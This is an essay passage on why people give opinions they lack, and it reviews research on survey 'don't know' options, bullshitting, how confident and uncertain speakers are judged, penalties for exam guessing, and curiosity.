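Many survey organisations deliberately leave out the "don't know" option. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that it encourages satisficing, where people choose an easy answer to avoid the effort of working out what they think. If so, surveys that offer the option miss opinions that people would have given with a little pressure. Krosnick's team examined surveys from around 1990 and found that the option reduced the number of answers without improving their quality. Adam Berinsky argued in 2004 that some Americans also say "don't know" about racial integration to hide an unpopular view.

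On this account, survey respondents can avoid effort, or "satisfice", either by giving an opinion they don't have or by saying they don't know when they do have one. Which is easier depends on whether the survey has a "don't know" button. Without one, a quick "positive" gets the respondent to the next screen, but when the button is there, clicking it is just as fast.

Krosnick's argument can be tested. If people who say "don't know" have much the same views as everyone else, offering that option should reduce the number of answers without changing the balance between support and opposition. If they have no views and would otherwise guess at random, leaving the option out should move the balance towards an even split.

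Elkjær and Wlezien found some support for both. Across all eight issues, the balance moved by an average of only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The changes were larger among people who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. These people divided almost evenly over the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, but when they had that option, only 39% of those with an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The changes on abortion and infrastructure were similar but smaller, while the best-informed people hardly changed on these issues. On three of the eight issues, though, the less informed group did not move in the direction expected from random guessing.

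Elkjær and Wlezien used these changes to estimate how many people had guessed. In a made-up example, 40% of people say "don't know" when they can, and the other 60% support a policy by 70 to 30. When "don't know" isn't offered, overall support is 64%. The 60% contribute 42 points of this (0.6 × 70), so the people who would have said "don't know" contribute the other 22, and 55% of them must support the policy (22 ÷ 0.4). If those of them with a real view support it at the same 70% rate as the first group, and those who guess support it at 50%, three quarters of them must be guessing, because (0.75 × 50) + (0.25 × 70) = 55.

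Elkjær and Wlezien estimated that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when they weren't given that option. The estimate was 73% for the least informed and 4% for the best informed. They assume that those who didn't answer at random had a real preference and would have said "don't know" only to avoid effort.

The German results cast doubt on that assumption. Removing the "don't know" button hardly changed the balance of opinion about the Environmental Court, so the same method would classify nearly all the extra answers as real preferences, even though nobody could have had a view of a court that did not exist. The method detects random guesses but misses guesses based on a name or a party. Among the people who would have said "don't know", the share with no real view of the policy may therefore be well above 37%.

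This also weakens Krosnick's case, since a stable balance does not show that the extra answers were any better informed. People who like the sound of an Environmental Court may be expressing a real preference for protecting the environment, and a researcher studying such general attitudes might reasonably leave out the no-opinion option. But it would be better to ask about the environment directly. For anyone who wants to know what people think of a particular law, the option seems worth the loss of some answers, at least when the law is obscure.

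### Feeling obliged to have an opinion

Some respondents choose "positive" even when they could click "don't know", perhaps because they feel they ought to have an opinion. Saving effort doesn't explain the choice, since either click takes the same time. Sturgis and Smith found that people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give pseudo-opinions, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Interest had a stronger effect when respondents rated it before being asked about the fictitious issue. After saying they were interested in politics, they may have found it awkward to admit that they had never heard of the issue.

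The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of pressure in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter, in his sense, says whatever suits the occasion without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Frankfurt thinks people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about something they don't understand. He traces some of it to a common belief that good citizens of a democracy should have a view on every subject, or at least on every matter of government. He expects the problem to be worse for people who think morality requires them to judge events all over the world.

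Frankfurt offers no evidence of how common this belief is, and his definition of bullshit doesn't fit all pseudo-opinions. A respondent who tries to guess what an Agricultural Trade Act might do cares about getting the answer right. Someone who clicks "positive" to reach the next screen is closer to what Frankfurt describes.

The psychologist John Petrocelli tested the effect of obligation in two experiments, which he reported in 2018. His paper, *Antecedents of bullshitting*, defines bullshitting as communicating with little or no regard for evidence, established knowledge or truth. In the first experiment, 594 people read online that a man called Jim had withdrawn from an election for a city council. They then had to suggest up to five reasons why. Jarrett (2018), in *The results are in from the first study*, explains that Petrocelli varied three things:

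- Half the participants had earlier read 13 facts about Jim, such as that he liked people to admire him.
- Half learned that they did not have to give any reasons if they didn't want to.
- Half expected judges who knew Jim very well to score their reasons.

Afterwards, participants rated how concerned they had been with evidence and established knowledge when writing each reason. Petrocelli used these ratings to measure bullshitting, but he never used that word with participants because he doubted that people would admit to it.

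By this measure, people bullshitted more if they knew nothing about Jim, if they felt obliged to answer or if they did not expect knowledgeable judges. Expecting such judges discouraged uninformed people only when they were free to say nothing, and those who felt obliged to answer still bullshitted a lot.

According to Poynter (2018), 234 psychology students in the second experiment explained opinions they already held on issues such as nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected an expert to evaluate what they wrote. The students admitted to the least bullshitting when they thought the expert disagreed with them, and to more when they thought the expert agreed or when they expected no expert. People seem to take more care over their reasons when they expect someone to challenge them.

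The ratings may measure honesty about guessing as well as indifference to the truth. Someone who knows nothing about Jim and has to suggest why he withdrew can't rely on evidence, however much they care about it. If they admit this afterwards, they count as bullshitting. The task therefore almost guarantees that people who know less about Jim will appear to bullshit more. Jarrett also regrets that Petrocelli did not have the answers judged independently, which would have helped to distinguish careless participants from candid ones.

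The effect of obligation is less trivial but has a similar problem. Participants who were free to stay silent could leave out reasons they had no evidence for, so the reasons they did write may have been better. If so, obligation would cause unsupported statements without making anyone care less about the truth. The expert in the second experiment might also have affected the ratings directly, if students who expected criticism wanted to believe they had been careful.

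Some evidence suggests that people can report this kind of behaviour accurately. In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) asked people how often they bullshit and found that their answers were related to overclaiming, or claiming to know things they cannot know. But the questionnaire covers general habits rather than particular answers, which are what Petrocelli's ratings cover.

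Some later research makes obligation part of the definition of bullshitting. *Bullshitting and bullibility* (2024) describes it partly in terms of situations where people are obliged to give opinions on things they know too little about. Under that definition, a link between obligation and bullshitting would not be a discovery. Petrocelli's experiment is more informative because he varied the obligation separately from the ratings.

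### Whether people believe what they answer

A pseudo-opinion is something a person says, and surveys record what people say much better than what they believe. We can learn almost nothing about belief from Petrocelli's first experiment, because he asked for possible reasons. A participant who wrote that Jim might have been ill was offering a guess or hypothesis and didn't have to believe it. In the second experiment, the students may well have believed in their positions on capital punishment, but their ratings concerned the reasons they gave, and people can give careless reasons for sincere beliefs.

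Frankfurt describes another kind of talk without belief, the bull session, in which friends try out views on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. Everyone understands that they may not mean what they say. Survey respondents and researchers have no such understanding, so a researcher may record a tentative answer as a settled opinion.

Elkjær and Wlezien have more direct evidence. Later in the same survey, they repeated three of their questions, on abortion, the estate tax and the capital gains tax, and swapped the conditions. People who had not been able to say "don't know" now could, and the results were much like those of the main experiment. Since hardly anyone had skipped a question the first time, some people must have given an opinion and withdrawn it within minutes. People don't normally abandon a settled belief that quickly, although a few may have had a view and chosen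 "don't know" because it was easier.

The swap also forced people in the other group to answer. One respondent said "don't know" about the estate tax, then had to choose a side a few pages later, having learned nothing in between. The respondent wrote to the researchers to complain and asked them to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

Not all such answers are so shallow. The German respondents who liked the Environmental Court may have believed, for those three seconds, that it existed and did good work. They may also have had no belief about the court and only a favourable feeling about the environment, and their clicks would have looked the same. Andersen and colleagues told participants at the end which organisations were invented, which was fair to them but meant that nobody could find out whether the opinions would have lasted. Respondents who had not been told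 might have soon forgotten the court, or might have mentioned it to a friend as something they approved of.

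## Saying "I don't know": what it costs and what it gains

People who feel obliged to have an opinion may expect others to think less of them if they admit they don't. Experiments on witnesses, advisers and public figures suggest that this fear is sometimes justified, but much depends on how speakers express their doubt and whether anyone checks their answers. Saying "I don't know" also affects how much of what people say is true. When an interviewer won't accept that answer, the answers people invent instead can change what they later remember.

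### Confident speakers before and after a mistake

Listeners often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It has some basis, since people who sound sure tend to know more. It also starts early. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) cites research in which two-year-olds preferred to imitate people who acted confidently.

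*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. When the key witness made no visible error, students believed an absolutely certain witness more than one who admitted doubt. When the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half, students found the confident witness less credible than the unsure one. Only about 12 students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 people had a similar result. Participants read about two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident, and at first they believed the confident one. They switched to the unsure one after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day.

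*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) suggests an explanation for these results: people judge how well a witness's confidence matches the facts. According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people take confidence as a sign of being right until they have evidence about that match. Correcting this assumption seems to take some effort. In another of Tenney's experiments, adults turned against a witness who had been wrongly certain about the colour of a ball, but adults with an extra mental load went on believing her, as five- and six-year-olds did.

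Listeners also need to find out that the speaker was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the correct weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong.

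In a second study, participants either could not learn how accurate the adviser was or had to pay to find out. Confident advisers now had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser seemed more confident. Unjustified confidence can therefore go undetected, because confidence makes people less likely to check an adviser's accuracy.

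A confident manner is harder to discredit than a confident statement. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 444 people chose a partner for guessing emotions from photographs of faces, with a cash prize. Both candidates had done a practice round. Some participants read statements in which one candidate said he had beaten the vast majority of people and the other said he had probably scored below average. The rest watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke timidly.

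At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. After they learned that both candidates had scored below average, support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the man in the video could plausibly deny having been overconfident, since he had never said he did well. In a later experiment, participants found such denials more believable from people who had shown confidence only in their manner.

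The researchers also tested whether a confident manner stays appealing after a failure. In their fifth experiment, 302 students played managers and watched two advisers recommend business decisions. Each adviser was right once and wrong once, but the confident adviser acted sure of both decisions, while the cautious one acted sure of only one. When students could hear what the decisions were, they lowered their ratings of the confident adviser after his failure until he rated no better than the cautious one, or slightly worse. With the sound off, his ratings fell less, and the two advisers ended up level. A confident manner is therefore risky when people can clearly tell which claim it accompanies.

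Readers punished overconfidence only mildly, even when the evidence was plain. In the first experiment, the cautious candidate had correctly predicted his own poor score, yet two in five readers still preferred the man who had boasted. Outside the laboratory, people seldom see two speakers' results side by side. Someone who offers a firm view on why two celebrities separated will probably never be corrected, so they have little reason to avoid sounding sure.

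### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Speakers can express doubt about themselves or about the world. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games with advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. Some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, some said they were not sure but thought the Cubs would win, and some said the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning.

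Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they rated advice that gave a percentage chance more highly than a flat prediction, and they rated "I am 57% confident" about the same as a flat prediction. They did not object to a range of possible scores or to being told that one team was "more likely" to win. The only uncertain advice they disliked was being told that a team would "probably" win.

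In the last two studies, people chose between two advisers, one who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. According to the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), 82.4% chose the second adviser when that adviser gave the approximate chance, and 16.2% did when the first adviser gave it. So about five in six preferred the approximate chance, whichever adviser gave it.

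People also seem to act on such advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had participants make a forecast, see another one, and choose which would determine their bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in a football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that people whose own forecast falls outside the range can see that it may be unreasonable. In most of these studies the advice came from a statistical model, which people may expect to give ranges, but in two it came from a human adviser.

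These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to be honest about an open question, but they don't show that saying "I don't know" has no downside. An adviser who gives a 57% chance claims to know the odds, whereas one who says "I'm not sure" leaves listeners to guess how much the advice is worth. The advice was also good, and it was about sports results, which everyone knows are uncertain. If Ruth asks a plumber about the knocking, he will probably do better to say that six out of ten such noises come from heating pipes than to shrug and suggest the pipes, but he can say this only if he has heard enough of them to know.

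Some listeners may even prefer moderate confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain, presumably because doubt shows good judgement only when there is real uncertainty.

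### When nobody could know the answer

Experts can sometimes show their expertise by saying they don't know. A careful person could count the windows of the White House, but nobody could count the leaves on all the world's trees, so anyone who seriously gives an exact number of leaves is showing poor judgment. *The better part of not knowing* (Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, 2015) calls admitting ignorance in such cases "virtuous ignorance". In the experiment, adults and children over nine chose confident informants for facts that people can find out, and informants who admitted ignorance for facts that nobody can. Children aged five to seven overwhelmingly chose the confident informant in both cases.

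In a second experiment, five- to eight-year-olds could say which facts would be harder to find out, but they still did not reject the person who claimed to know them exactly, so the younger children had not simply failed to notice which questions were impossible. Birch and colleagues found something similar in 662 children aged 3 to 12. From about four, children preferred a person whose confidence was justified over one whose confidence was not, but even seven- and eight-year-olds gave no credit to people who hesitated for good reason.

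Adults can give a speaker credit for saying "I don't know" only if they recognise that the question is unanswerable. That is obvious for the number of leaves in the world, but less so for next year's election result or a stranger's motive. A listener who assumes that a well-informed person would know the answer may mistake honest ignorance for incompetence. Speakers can reduce this risk by making clear that nobody knows. The wording may also matter. In an experiment from *Varieties of Ignorance*, people thought an expert was more knowledgeable and more curious if the expert said "It's unknown" rather than "It's a mystery".

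### Declining to take sides

On moral and political questions, listeners may doubt that a speaker who takes no side really has no view. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, ran 11 experiments on this with 4,383 participants. In one, people read about a judge, a businessman or a politician who declined to take a side on an issue such as abortion. Participants guessed that the speaker leaned the opposite way from the audience, whether the audience was liberal or conservative.

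Participants also trusted speakers who declined to take a side less than speakers who openly disagreed with them. In another experiment, a businessman running for office either said he couldn't take a side on whether football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem or openly disagreed with his audience. On a seven-point scale, participants who shared the audience's view rated their trust in him at an average of 3.25 when he took no side and 5.01 when he disagreed.

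The distrust affected decisions about money. Participants stated their view on gun ownership and then chose a partner for a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Given a choice between someone who had stated the opposite view and someone who had declined to take a side, 61% chose the person who disagreed with them. When participants couldn't choose their partner, however, they cooperated about equally often with people who disagreed with them (73%) and people who took no side (71%), compared with 90% for people who agreed with them.

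Silver and Shaw think that when a speaker declines to take a side, listeners suspect a hidden opinion, since a speaker who agreed with the audience would have good reason to say so. A made-up example shows why this inference is sensible but unfair to people who are really undecided. Suppose 100 speakers face an audience that supports a law, and 40 of them support it, 40 oppose it and 20 have no view. If 4 supporters, 20 opponents and all 20 undecided speakers decline to take a side, opponents outnumber supporters five to one among those who decline, so declining is a sign of opposition. But 20 of the 44 who declined really had no view, and listeners can't tell which ones.

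Listeners stopped distrusting neutral people when they had reason to believe the neutrality was sincere. In one scenario, a candidate wouldn't take a side on border security at a rally. Participants who also read that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral gave her a trust rating of 5.02, compared with 3.04 from those who didn't. That was about the same as the rating for a candidate who openly disagreed with the audience (5.21). A judge who called himself neutral on gun control was also more trusted if he was about to retire than if he was seeking re-election. People don't seem to dislike neutrality itself, at least in these cases.

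Few speakers can offer a private conversation as evidence, but they can give a reason. In another experiment, participants imagined their friends asking a new acquaintance about gun control. The table shows average ratings of how trustworthy the acquaintance seemed, and how informed and knowledgeable they seemed about gun control.

| What the acquaintance said | Trustworthy | Informed |
|---|---|---|
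| Disagreed with the group | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Would rather not take sides, no reason given | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Avoids discussing politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Sees good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Doesn't know enough to have an opinion | 5.04 | 2.79 |

Claiming ignorance recovered most of the lost trust, and the remaining difference from open disagreement could be due to chance. Silver and Shaw describe the low score in the second column as a substantial cost to perceived competence. But participants rated only how much the acquaintance knew about gun control, so a low score means they believed the acquaintance's claim to know little about it. The experiment doesn't show that anyone thought the acquaintance less intelligent or less able in general.

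People seem to misjudge these reactions. Silver and Shaw asked 495 other people to imagine that they wanted a promotion, needed their colleagues' trust and disagreed with them about a political issue. 63% said they would try to stay out of it if a colleague asked for their opinion. Of the responses that avoided taking a side, about half gave no reason, the approach participants trusted least in the gun control experiment. Only 15% pleaded ignorance.

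More recent research suggests that neutrality can also look immoral. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on 11 studies in which people rated someone who claimed to be neutral on a controversial issue as about as immoral as someone who disagreed with them. However, according to the Rotman School of Management, participants rated a person who opted out of the conversation completely as morally equal to one who agreed with them. This is hard to reconcile with the distrust that Silver and Shaw found, unless claiming to be neutral or refusing to take a side invites more suspicion than leaving the discussion. In Emory Business' *The Hidden Costs of Staying Neutral*, a researcher explains that people who prefer to stay neutral tend to have a better impression of others who do.

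Admitting ignorance is therefore most likely to harm speakers when listeners think a competent person would know the answer, when a confident rival is available and when nobody will check who was right. On a moral issue, speakers who don't give their reasons also raise the suspicion that they are hiding something. Speakers are more likely to gain from admitting ignorance when the question is plainly unanswerable or when the truth will come out. They can often limit the damage by saying what they do know, such as the odds or why the evidence is inconclusive. On most everyday questions, such as Ruth's about the squirrels, nobody will suspect her of hiding an opinion, so the worst she risks is seeming uninformed.

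### Choosing which memories to report

Whatever it does to a person's reputation, declining to answer can make the remaining answers more accurate. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith explained how in a 1996 paper on memory. Suppose a police officer asks a witness what colour a getaway car was. In their model, the witness goes through four steps:

1. She searches her memory and retrieves the best answer she can find, perhaps "green".
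2. She assesses how likely it is to be right.
3. She compares this probability with a threshold, which depends on how much she values being accurate over being informative.
4. She answers "green" if the probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise says she doesn't know.

The model separates what people remember from what they choose to report. Two witnesses with equally good memories can give very different testimony if one has a higher threshold. The model also separates quantity, the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, from accuracy, the share of the answers they give that are correct.

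Suppose the officer asks ten questions and the witness is well calibrated. Her credence is 0.9 in four of her answers, 0.6 in three and 0.2 in the other three. The table shows the average results to expect at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (must answer) | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |

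Withholding the three weakest answers removes 2.4 errors and loses 0.6 right answers. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes another 1.2 errors but loses 1.8 right answers. The first "don't knows" therefore lose few right answers for each error they remove, and later ones lose more.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model with general-knowledge questions. When participants had to answer every question, they rated their confidence in each answer. When they could skip questions, they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. They mostly gave the answers they had been confident about and withheld the rest. Being able to skip questions made their answers considerably more accurate but somewhat reduced their quantity. A heavier penalty for errors made people more selective, which increased accuracy and reduced quantity further.

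The gain depends on whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If the witness felt equally sure of all ten answers, she would have no basis for choosing which to withhold. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith used some questions that people tend to get wrong with confidence. One question of this type is the capital of Australia, which many people are sure is Sydney. Being free to withhold answers improved accuracy much less on such questions. Someone willing to say "I don't know" can still often be wrong about things they think they know.

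### Interviews that welcome "don't know"

A witness may set a low threshold for answering because she thinks the interviewer wants an answer, and interviewers can try to correct this. In a 2013 paper, the psychologists Scoboria and Fisico studied the effects of encouraging people to say "don't know" and asking what they meant by it. Some of the questions had answers, while others were about details that had never been there. They found that both practices improved the quality of the interviews.

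Encouraging witnesses to say "I don't know" should help most with questions that have no answer. If a police officer asks a witness what colour a man's scarf was, and the man wore no scarf, any colour she names will be wrong, so she can't lose a correct answer by declining. When a question does have an answer, some of her doubtful answers would have been right, and she loses those by declining.

The follow-up question matters because "I don't know" is ambiguous. The witness may mean that she has forgotten the colour of the scarf, or that she doesn't remember a scarf at all. The second is useful evidence that there wasn't one, and an officer who writes down "don't know" and moves on will miss it. Similarly, Ruth and her sleeping brother both said "I don't know", and the difference between their answers became clear only when someone asked why they didn't know.

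### Invented answers that become memories

Some interviewers refuse to accept "don't know". Maria Zaragoza and colleagues studied the effects of this in an experiment published in 2001. Participants watched a film clip and then had to answer every question about it, guessing if necessary. Some questions were about things that had not happened, such as where a character bled after a fall that drew no blood. People resisted these questions but eventually made up an answer, perhaps that his knee was bleeding. The interviewer sometimes responded neutrally and sometimes told them they were right.

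A week later, some participants remembered seeing the details they had invented. This happened more often when the interviewer had confirmed the answer, which gave people a reason to trust it even though the detail was not in the film.

In a 2008 study, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza pressed people to make up whole events instead of single details. Participants resisted strongly, and after one week few had false memories of what they had made up. After eight weeks, however, they included the invented events nearly half the time when they recounted the film unprompted. People may gradually forget that they made something up while still remembering what it was.

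Chrobak and Zaragoza reported in 2013 that people were more likely to develop a false memory of something they had made up when it explained something they had really seen. If this also applies outside the laboratory, an interviewer who demands to know why something happened may do more lasting harm than one who demands to know what colour something was.

These experiments put participants under heavy pressure, and the participants had watched a film, so they had genuine memories into which an invention could fit. The results don't show that every casual guess becomes a belief. They do suggest that a person who knew in March that "his knee" was pure invention may sincerely remember the blood in May. People sometimes defend guessing on the grounds that nobody has to believe a guess, and this defence may therefore weaken with time.

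### How sure to be before answering

Koriat and Goldsmith's model requires a threshold, and simple arithmetic shows where to set it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. Someone with a credence of p in their best answer gains 1 point with probability p and loses c points with probability 1 − p. They should answer when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

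1. p > (1 − p) × c
2. p + (p × c) > c
3. p > c/(1 + c)

The table applies the rule to four penalties, and its last column shows the average result of answering with a credence of 0.6.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer if credence is above | Average points at a credence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 |

The same person with the same evidence should therefore answer in the first three cases and say "don't know" in the fourth. The third case, where c is 1, matches the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people gained or lost ten cents for each answer about details in films.

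When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering can only add points, so it is best to answer every question. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Anna knows 60 answers and leaves the other 40 blank, so she scores 60. Ben knows only 50, but he guesses blindly on the rest and gets a quarter of them right on average, so he beats Anna with 62.5. With a penalty of 1/3 point per wrong answer, he would lose 12.5 points for his 37.5 wrong answers, which cancels his gain from guessing and leaves him with 50.

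Examiners chose such penalties for this reason. On a question with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but guessing still helps someone who can rule out an option. If they rule out one of four, a guess among the other three has a one in three chance of being right and gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3), or 1/9 of a point.

Outside exams, "don't know" rarely scores exactly zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and admitting ignorance loses d points. Answering is then worthwhile whenever the probability of being right, p, is above (c − d)/(1 + c). If c is 1, raising d from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. If admitting ignorance loses as many points as being wrong, the threshold is zero, and a person who cares only about the score should always answer. The experiments on advisers suggest that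 this can easily happen, because when listeners never check, a wrong answer does the speaker little harm, while admitting doubt does some harm at once.

The rule also relies on accurate credences. The untrained participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study were wrong about 15% of the answers they were certain of. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points, the threshold would be 0.9, so they would give these answers and lose an average of half a point on each (0.85 − 0.15 × 9). High stakes therefore call for caution even about answers that feel certain. A scoring system can also reward people for stating a probability, instead of making them choose between an answer and a blank.

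### Who leaves questions blank

Penalties for wrong answers affect people differently, even when they know the same amount. In an experiment published in 2014, the economist Katherine Coffman (then publishing as Katherine Baldiga) gave men and women practice questions from American history exams. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women skipped significantly more questions than men when there was a small one. She found no difference between them in knowledge or confidence, and differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others who knew as much.

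Chile's university entrance exam provided a test outside the laboratory when it stopped deducting points for wrong answers. Coffman and David Klinowski reported in 2020 that this change reduced a large gap between men and women in the number of questions they skipped. It also narrowed the gap in their scores, mainly among the strongest candidates. A drop over time could have other causes, but this result agrees with the experiment, so the penalty was probably partly responsible for the gaps.

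A penalty for wrong answers is meant to reward people for admitting ignorance, but it can lower the scores of those who admit it too readily. When the penalty is set so that blind guesses break even, a candidate with any useful knowledge of a question gains on average by answering, so cautious candidates who skip it lose points. Removing the penalty treats cautious and bold candidates more equally, but then the score no longer distinguishes knowledge from luck, and nobody has a reason to leave a blank. Pupils who spend years taking tests without a penalty learn that any answer is better than none, and they may carry the habit over to questions where a wrong answer does harm.

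## Curiosity: wanting the answer

A curious person wants the answer itself, whereas a candidate who guesses in an exam may want only the mark. Psychologists call the desire for knowledge epistemic curiosity. In *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, Buyalskaya and Camerer describe it as a drive to obtain information that has no practical use. Ruth has a practical reason to find out what is in her attic, since an animal could damage the wiring. But she might be just as eager to know what was in the attic if she were staying one night in somebody else's house.

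Curiosity might protect people from unfounded opinions, because someone who wants the true answer has a reason to keep looking for it. But curiosity might also lead them to accept a poor answer just so they can stop wondering.

### Conflict, gaps and expected learning

In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne suggested that a question people can't answer makes several possible responses compete. This conflict raises their arousal, a state of alertness and tension, and learning the answer lowers it. Berlyne also found that animals and humans are more curious about new things than familiar ones. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (Spitzer, Janz and colleagues, 2023) calls this the novelty theory and takes it to mean that people should be most curious about what they know least about.

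George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. He compared it to hunger. A little knowledge, like a first bite of food, makes people want much more, so the gap grows at first and then closes as they learn the rest. People don't wonder who won an election in a country they have never heard of, but they may badly want to know after reading half an article about a close race there.

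In other accounts, curiosity depends on what people expect to gain by learning. Spitzer and colleagues describe a model by Dubey and Griffiths in which people are most curious about information that is likely to be useful again. In this model, the situation determines where curiosity is highest.

The theories make different predictions about how curious someone will be after guessing the answer to a trivia question and saying how likely the guess is to be right. If curiosity follows novelty, it should be highest at a confidence of 0 and fall as confidence rises. If Loewenstein is right, it should be low at both ends and highest somewhere in the middle. If it follows expected learning, it should be highest at low confidence when every answer is equally easy to learn and equally useful. But a beginner may expect to learn little from an answer they don't think they will understand, which would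 move the peak towards the middle.

### Trivia questions and middling confidence

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested Loewenstein's prediction on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students read 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). They silently guessed each answer, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence from 0% to 100%.

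Curiosity was highest when confidence was about one half. The researchers summarised the ratings with a formula in which P is confidence in the guess and curiosity is measured in standard deviations from each student's own average:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

The formula predicts curiosity of −0.49 at a confidence of 0, about +0.51 at 0.5 and −0.88 at 1. Ruth's credence in her best guess, an animal, is 0.45, almost exactly where curiosity peaks. But curiosity correlated with P(1 − P) at 0.44, so the formula's main term accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

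P(1 − P) measures only how unsure people are that their *guess* is right, which can differ from how unsure they are about the *answer*. Suppose a detective has two equally likely suspects. Her confidence in either is 0.5, so P(1 − P) is 0.25. With ten equally likely suspects, her confidence in any one is 0.1 and P(1 − P) falls to 0.09, although she is much further from knowing who did it. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that takes every possible answer into account, rises from 1 bit to about 3.3 bits. Buyalskaya and Camerer report that researchers most often model curiosity with entropy and that maximum entropy attracts people's attention. If so, the detective should be more curious with ten suspects, and it is unclear why curiosity about trivia falls when confidence is low.

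One possible reason is that people know least about topics they don't care about. Spitzer and colleagues therefore also had participants rate how important it was to know each answer, using 20 of the original trivia questions with 41 people and 20 questions about COVID-19 with another 38. Overall, curiosity again peaked at middling confidence in both experiments. But when people thought an answer was important, they were most curious at low to moderate confidence, and the middle peak appeared mainly for answers they considered less important. Importance ratings alone predicted curiosity better than confidence ratings did. That comparison may overstate the role of importance, because people who have just said they are curious about an answer may be more likely to rate it as important.

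Dubey and Griffiths directly changed how useful the answers were. After rating the trivia questions, participants could wait ten seconds to see each answer, and they knew they would earn money for correct answers on a later quiz. When every question was equally likely to appear in the quiz, people mostly waited for answers they had little confidence about. When questions they felt confident about were more likely to appear, they mostly waited for answers they were moderately sure of. This fits the model, but people may wait for an answer that will earn them money without being curious about it. In the ratings they gave before they heard about the quiz, both groups showed the usual peak in curiosity at moderate confidence.

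*The limits of curiosity?* separates people's confidence that they have the relevant knowledge from their confidence that their answer is correct. Curiosity was high when people had low or medium confidence in their knowledge, so there was no clear peak in the middle. It also rose steadily with their confidence in their answer. Loewenstein's theory doesn't predict this rise, since people who are nearly sure should have only a small gap left to close. They may have wanted to confirm their answer rather than to find out what the answer was.

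Curiosity therefore peaks at moderate confidence for trivia that people have no particular reason to care about, but it does not seem to do so in general. Many of the questions on which people give unfounded opinions are trivia of this kind. For example, someone who has read that two celebrities separated knows just enough to wonder why.

### Paying for useless answers

Kang and colleagues also tested whether people would give something up for an answer. Ten students saw 50 questions and had 25 tokens. Each answer took one token, so they could see only half the answers. Twenty others had to wait 5 to 25 seconds to see an answer. Both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious about the answer, and this pattern was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 people individually.

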